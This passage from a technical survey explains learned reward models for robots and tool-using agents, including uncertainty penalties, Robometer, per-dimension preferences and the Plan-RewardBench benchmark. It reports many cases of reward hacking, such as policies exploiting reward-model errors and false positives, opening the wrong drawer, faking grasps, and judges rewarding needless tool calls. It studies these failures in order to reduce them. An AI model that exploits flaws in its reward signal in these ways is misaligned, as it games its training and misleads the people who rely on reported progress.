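But fresh labels do not always help. Tien and colleagues ran 50 further rounds, each with comparisons of ten trajectories from the latest policy. The policy still performed poorly, even though the reward model remained accurate on test pairs. They had started from a reward model and a policy that had already gone wrong, whereas Christiano and colleagues trained both together from the start, which may explain the different results. New labels can also make the reward model worse. *FLoRA* (2025) warns that fitting a reward model too closely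 to one part of the state space can make it forget what it learned about the rest.

Another approach is to penalise uncertain rewards. For language models, *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) subtracts a multiple of the reward model's uncertainty from its reward. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes two versions that use several reward models, one taking the lowest of their rewards and the other subtracting a multiple of the rewards' variance from their average.

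Suppose three models assign rewards of 5, −1 and −1 to the rare move left from cell 3. The average is 1 and the variance is 8. Taking the lowest reward gives −1, and subtracting half the variance from the average gives −3, so the agent no longer gains by going back and forth under either rule. But taking the lowest reward can be too cautious, and may make the agent avoid good behaviour just because it is unfamiliar.

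The size of the uncertainty penalty also matters. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) tested this on a four-legged robot, penalising uncertainty in a learned model of the robot's movements rather than of its reward. The policy exploited the model's errors when the penalty's multiplier was 0.5 or less, but not when it was 1.

These penalties work only if the models disagree where they are wrong. If the larger cube is red in every training pair, all three models may learn to reward red, and so agree completely. Tien and colleagues tried a different penalty, based on a network trained to recognise behaviour unlike the labelled data. None of the four strengths they tested helped, and the agent learned to exploit the penalty as well.

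### What potential-based shaping can prevent

Many of these errors would do less harm in a potential, because shaping leaves the optimal policies of the task reward unchanged. Suppose the feeding robot had a correct task reward for getting food into the mouth and used the faulty distance score only as a potential. It might move the spoon past the mouth at first, but it would gain nothing in the long run by keeping the spoon behind the head. The experiments with VLM labels fit this pattern, because the labels that held back RL-VLM-F on several tasks did not hold back learning when the fitted score was used as a potential.

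Shaping does not correct a wrong task reward. Robometer's published training method, for example, ends an episode when the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. In the drawer task, Luo and colleagues found that the estimate passed this threshold in 89% of wrong-drawer runs and only 73% of successes. If a designer used that test as the task reward, wrong-drawer runs would earn more on average than successes, and shaping would preserve that advantage. Similarly, if the robot hand's task reward relies on the same camera view as the labeller, a fake grasp earns reward, and a good potential may only help the agent learn to fake the grasp sooner.

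## Can one reward model judge trajectories from many tasks?

Most of the reward models described so far cover a single task. A model fitted to clips of a robot opening a door can't judge how well the robot folds a towel, so each new task needs new labels. A general reward model instead takes a video and a written instruction, and estimates how far the robot has got with the task. Researchers train the model once on many tasks, and a designer then only has to describe a new task to use it.

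The instruction matters because the same image, such as an open drawer, can show the end of one task and the start of another. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey the field in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* and find that most models take the goal in words, which are easy to supply but can leave out physical details.

### Robometer

Robometer, the reward model that gave high scores for opening the wrong drawer, is one of the largest examples. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter VLM on about 1.06 million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot and from videos of people. The total counts some runs more than once because several cameras filmed them.

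One part of the loss trains the model to estimate progress within a successful demonstration. This part assumes that progress is proportional to time, so frame t of T has a target of t/T. The model receives eight frames, so the third has a target of 3/8. This rule doesn't work for failures. A robot that lifts a cup and then drops it has not made steady progress, and scoring every frame of such runs by hand would take a lot of work.

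Failed runs therefore enter training mainly through a second loss, which compares trajectories. The network takes two videos and outputs the probability that the first fulfils the instruction better. A separate output calculates this probability from both videos together, whereas the Bradley-Terry model would use the difference between their scores. The loss is the usual cross-entropy. Agents train on the progress estimate, so the comparisons help them only by changing the parts of the network that both outputs share.

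### Comparisons without raters

Liang and colleagues built the pairs automatically in three ways:

- **Success and failure.** Two runs have the same instruction but different outcomes, and the more successful one wins.
- **Rewound video.** The program takes part of a successful run and plays some of it backwards, so that a robot seems to put down what it has just picked up. The original wins, and the progress targets fall during the reversed part.
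- **Mismatched tasks.** The program takes runs of two different tasks and picks one of the two instructions. The run that belongs to it wins, and the other has a progress target of 0 throughout.

Nobody labelled these pairs, but some depend on earlier judgements. One dataset came with partial-success scores from human evaluators. In another, a VLM had decided which runs succeeded. Liang and colleagues checked the trajectories with a second VLM and discarded 45% of them. They also spent about two minutes per source watching ten runs to mark when the task was actually finished.

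Real failures are scarce in the data. Only about 140,000 trajectories come from the datasets that mix successes and failures, and about 100,000 of those are simulated. Artificial failures supplement the real ones, but Zhang and colleagues warn that the artificial ones must be physically plausible. If a video shows spilled water flowing back into a cup, a model could learn to recognise reversed video instead of lost progress.

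### Ranking unseen runs

Liang and colleagues tested Robometer on six new datasets from three universities, with 500 comparisons from each. When the two runs differed in quality, it ranked the better one higher 82.5% of the time on average, ranging from 75% to 90%. When they showed different tasks, it ranked the right one higher 97.6% of the time. GPT-5 mini, prompted as in RL-VLM-F, scored 55.5% and 65.1%, but it was given only the last frame of each run. Two of the datasets contain 24 and 27 runs, which make only 276 and 351 different pairs, so the 500 comparisons from each must repeat some pairs.

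These figures describe the comparison output. The progress estimate was tested by ranking runs by their final reward and measuring Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The table shows the results when parts of the training were left out.

| Training | Kendall's τ | Average gap in final reward between successes and failures |
|---|---|---|
| Progress loss only | 0.29 | 0.08 |
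| With comparisons, but no failed runs | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failed runs | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The comparisons therefore improved the progress estimate, even though a separate output produces it. In *Event2Reward*, by contrast, accurate rankings did not lead to accurate estimates from a separate progress output. Much of the gain did not require real failures. Removing rewound videos, the most important of the three kinds of pair, lowered τ from 0.64 to 0.48.

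### Training robots with it

Liang and colleagues used Robometer to improve π0, a general-purpose robot policy, on a real robot arm. The robot had to move a bowl from a cluttered dish rack to the table. After about 40 minutes of practice, its success rate had risen from 20% to 85%. With RoboReward, another general reward model, the rate reached 55%. In a two-stage task, putting corn in a pot and then covering the pot, the rate rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and did not rise with RoboReward. Each figure comes from 20 attempts.

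RoboReward often gave the highest score when the robot moved the wrong object, and Robometer did not. However, in the drawer experiments by Luo and colleagues, training with Robometer made the robot open the wrong drawer more often. The results may differ because a bowl looks different from the objects around it, whereas the middle drawer differs from the upper one mainly in position. Luo and colleagues point out that VLMs are known to be weak at spatial relations. A general reward model can thus be reliable on one new task and unreliable on another, depending on what separates success from failure.

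The wording of the goal also affects a reward model's output. In a coffee-making task, Robometer's progress estimate stalled or fell when the instruction was brief, but rose steadily when it listed the steps.

### Criteria that people name themselves

An instruction such as "put the toast on the plate" doesn't specify how to do it. One robot may pick up the toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic, while another uses the spatula but drops the toast. A labeller choosing the better trajectory overall must weigh hygiene against success, and the label doesn't record how they weighed them.

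In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), people compare two runs on each of several dimensions, such as speed or hygiene, which they can name in their own words. The reward model takes the dimension's name as part of its input, and the Bradley-Terry formula applies to each dimension.

If the first run scores 2 for speed and 0 for care, and the second scores 1 for both, the model predicts that 73% of labellers will call the first run faster and 27% will call it more careful. Because the criteria's names are text, the model can treat "fast" and "speed" as nearly the same criterion.

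The policy learns to imitate all the recorded runs, each with its scores listed in the prompt, rather than maximising the scores directly. At test time, the designer puts high scores in the prompt. The table compares success rates on a real robot with those of the same method trained on overall preferences. In the middle column, labellers gave about as many labels as in the last column or, for the shorts, spent more time labelling.

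| Task | Overall preference, same number of pairs | Overall preference, more pairs | Separate dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | 64% | 77% | 94% |
| Plating toast | 0% | 10% | 70% |
| Folding shorts | 25% | 30% | 55% |

With 20 attempts per method, the gain on the shorts could be due to chance, but the gain on the toast is too large for that. According to the paper, the toast task is also the only real-robot task for which labellers chose the dimensions freely. They used 41 names, which fall into six topics. The researchers fixed the list for the other tasks, so most of the evidence supports using separate dimensions rather than letting labellers name them.

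Each label took a little over half as long to collect as an overall preference, because one viewing of a pair yielded several labels. Separate scores also let the policy combine qualities that never occurred together in the recorded runs. In a simulated task, those runs placed a nut quickly on the left peg but slowly on the right one. The policy trained on separate scores placed it on the right peg in 253 steps, while policies trained on overall preferences took more than 390.

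Torne and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each task, so their method generalises across criteria and not across tasks.

### Agents that use tools

Language agents also produce trajectories, which consist of user messages, calls to tools such as a search engine or a calendar, the tools' output and the agent's replies. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, built Plan-RewardBench to test how well reward models and AI judges compare such trajectories. Of its 1,171 pairs, 484 are about planning, 361 are about recovering from errors, 275 involve tasks where no available tool is suitable, and 51 are about refusing unsafe requests.

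Wang and colleagues had several language models attempt each task, which produced 70% of the trajectories. For another 22%, a language model made small changes to a good trajectory, such as having the agent ignore a constraint the user had updated. Simple rules inserted errors into the remaining 8%, for example by repeating a failed call unchanged.

AI judges then used a written rubric to score every trajectory three times from 1 to 5, and the median became its score. If the three scores differed by two points or more, a further review either settled the score or dropped the trajectory. The program paired high-scoring trajectories with lower-scoring ones of similar length, and kept a pair only if a judge comparing the two directly ranked them in the same order. The paper lists only two judge models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, so at least two of the three scores must have come from the same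 model.

To check the labels, two people independently compared 291 of the pairs. Cohen's kappa between the two was 0.71 for planning, 0.75 for error recovery, 0.81 for unsuitable tools and 0.86 for refusals. These values are good evidence that people can agree on an answer for most pairs, but they don't measure whether the AI judges chose the same answer.

The table shows the accuracy of some of the models tested. Guessing would give 50%. A scalar reward model scores each trajectory separately, while an AI judge compares two and picks one. The average gives equal weight to seven categories, four of them about planning.

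| Model | Average | Hardest planning tasks | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus (AI judge) | 70.0% | 68.8% | 55.9% |
| INF-ORM, 70 billion parameters (scalar) | 69.2% | 65.0% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5 (AI judge) | 68.5% | 45.8% | 84.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters (scalar) | 66.5% | 61.4% | 56.9% |
| Llama 3.2 (AI judge) | 50.7% | 36.2% | 49.5% |

No model was good at everything, and newer models may well do better. The differences between the top averages are too small to matter, but GPT-5's lead on refusals is large, even though it rests on only 51 pairs. Some mistakes would be harmful in training. Judges tended to favour agents that made unnecessary tool calls, so an agent trained on their choices could learn to make them too.

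Accuracy also depended on length, staying fairly stable below 4,000 tokens but falling sharply above 32,000, where several models did worse than guessing. AI judges declined most steeply, probably because they have to read both trajectories at once. But few pairs can be that long, since trajectories average 1,200 to 6,600 tokens, depending on the category. The number of turns had a less regular effect. AI judges were right 60% of the time on trajectories of up to five turns, 72% at 16 to 20 turns and 66% above 30, while scalar models fell to 52% above 30.

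### What can AI labels show about AI judges?

A score on this benchmark measures agreement with two AI models that follow a particular rubric. Suppose that 10% of the labels are wrong. A perfect judge would then score 90%. A judge that scores 70% could be right on anything from 60% of the pairs, if it makes all the labellers' mistakes, to 80%, if it makes none of them. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, two of the models tested, may share some of those mistakes because they are closely related to the labellers.

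The filtering also removed cases on which the AI labellers could not agree, and these are probably harder than the rest. A low score on the benchmark is therefore better evidence that a judge is weak than a high score is that it is strong, since a judge that hardly beats guessing on pairs with clear answers is unlikely to do well on unclear ones. The most reliable labels are those for the inserted errors, because the flaw is known without asking a model.

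### Does ranking accuracy predict usefulness?

Some evidence suggests that judging trajectories more accurately improves an agent's results. Liang and colleagues trained agents with the different versions of Robometer on two simulated tasks, and the version that ranked runs best also led to the fastest learning. Wang and colleagues had an agent attempt each task in another benchmark four times, then had five of their evaluators each pick the best attempt. Picking at random gave a score of 49.3, and always picking the best attempt would have given 61.5. Using Qwen-Plus as the evaluator gave 55.1, almost half of the possible gain, while using Llama 3.2 gave only 49.4.

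Choosing among four finished attempts is much safer than training, though, because the agent never gets to search for behaviour that the judge overrates. Training also changes which comparisons matter. Luo and colleagues write Robometer's accuracy in the drawer task as a weighted average,

accuracy = λ × accuracy against wrong-drawer runs + (1 − λ) × accuracy against other failures,

where λ is the share of failures that open the wrong drawer. Before training, λ was 0.17. The overall accuracy of 85% combined 54% against wrong-drawer runs with about 91% against other failures. Training with Robometer raised λ to 0.34. Even if the accuracy within each group stayed the same, the overall figure would fall to 78%. A fixed set of pairs misses this, because its mix of failures does not change with the policy.

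Rankings also don't show how high the scores are. Suppose one reward model scores successes at 0.9 and failures at 0.1, while another scores successes at 0.9 and failures at 0.85. Both rank every success above every failure, but if training counts any score above 0.6 as a success, the second model rewards every failure. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), an agent learned from a VLM that judged whether a nut-assembly task was complete. The predicted reward rose during training because the agent exploited false positives, but the agent never completed the task.

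For this reason, *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) also measures precision, the share of marked successes that are real. In the dish-rack experiment, RoboReward marked success 51 times and was right 6 times, a precision of 12%. Robometer marked success 18 times and was always right. Their ranking results on the unseen datasets, a τ of 0.50 for RoboReward and 0.64 for Robometer, gave little indication of such a large difference in precision.
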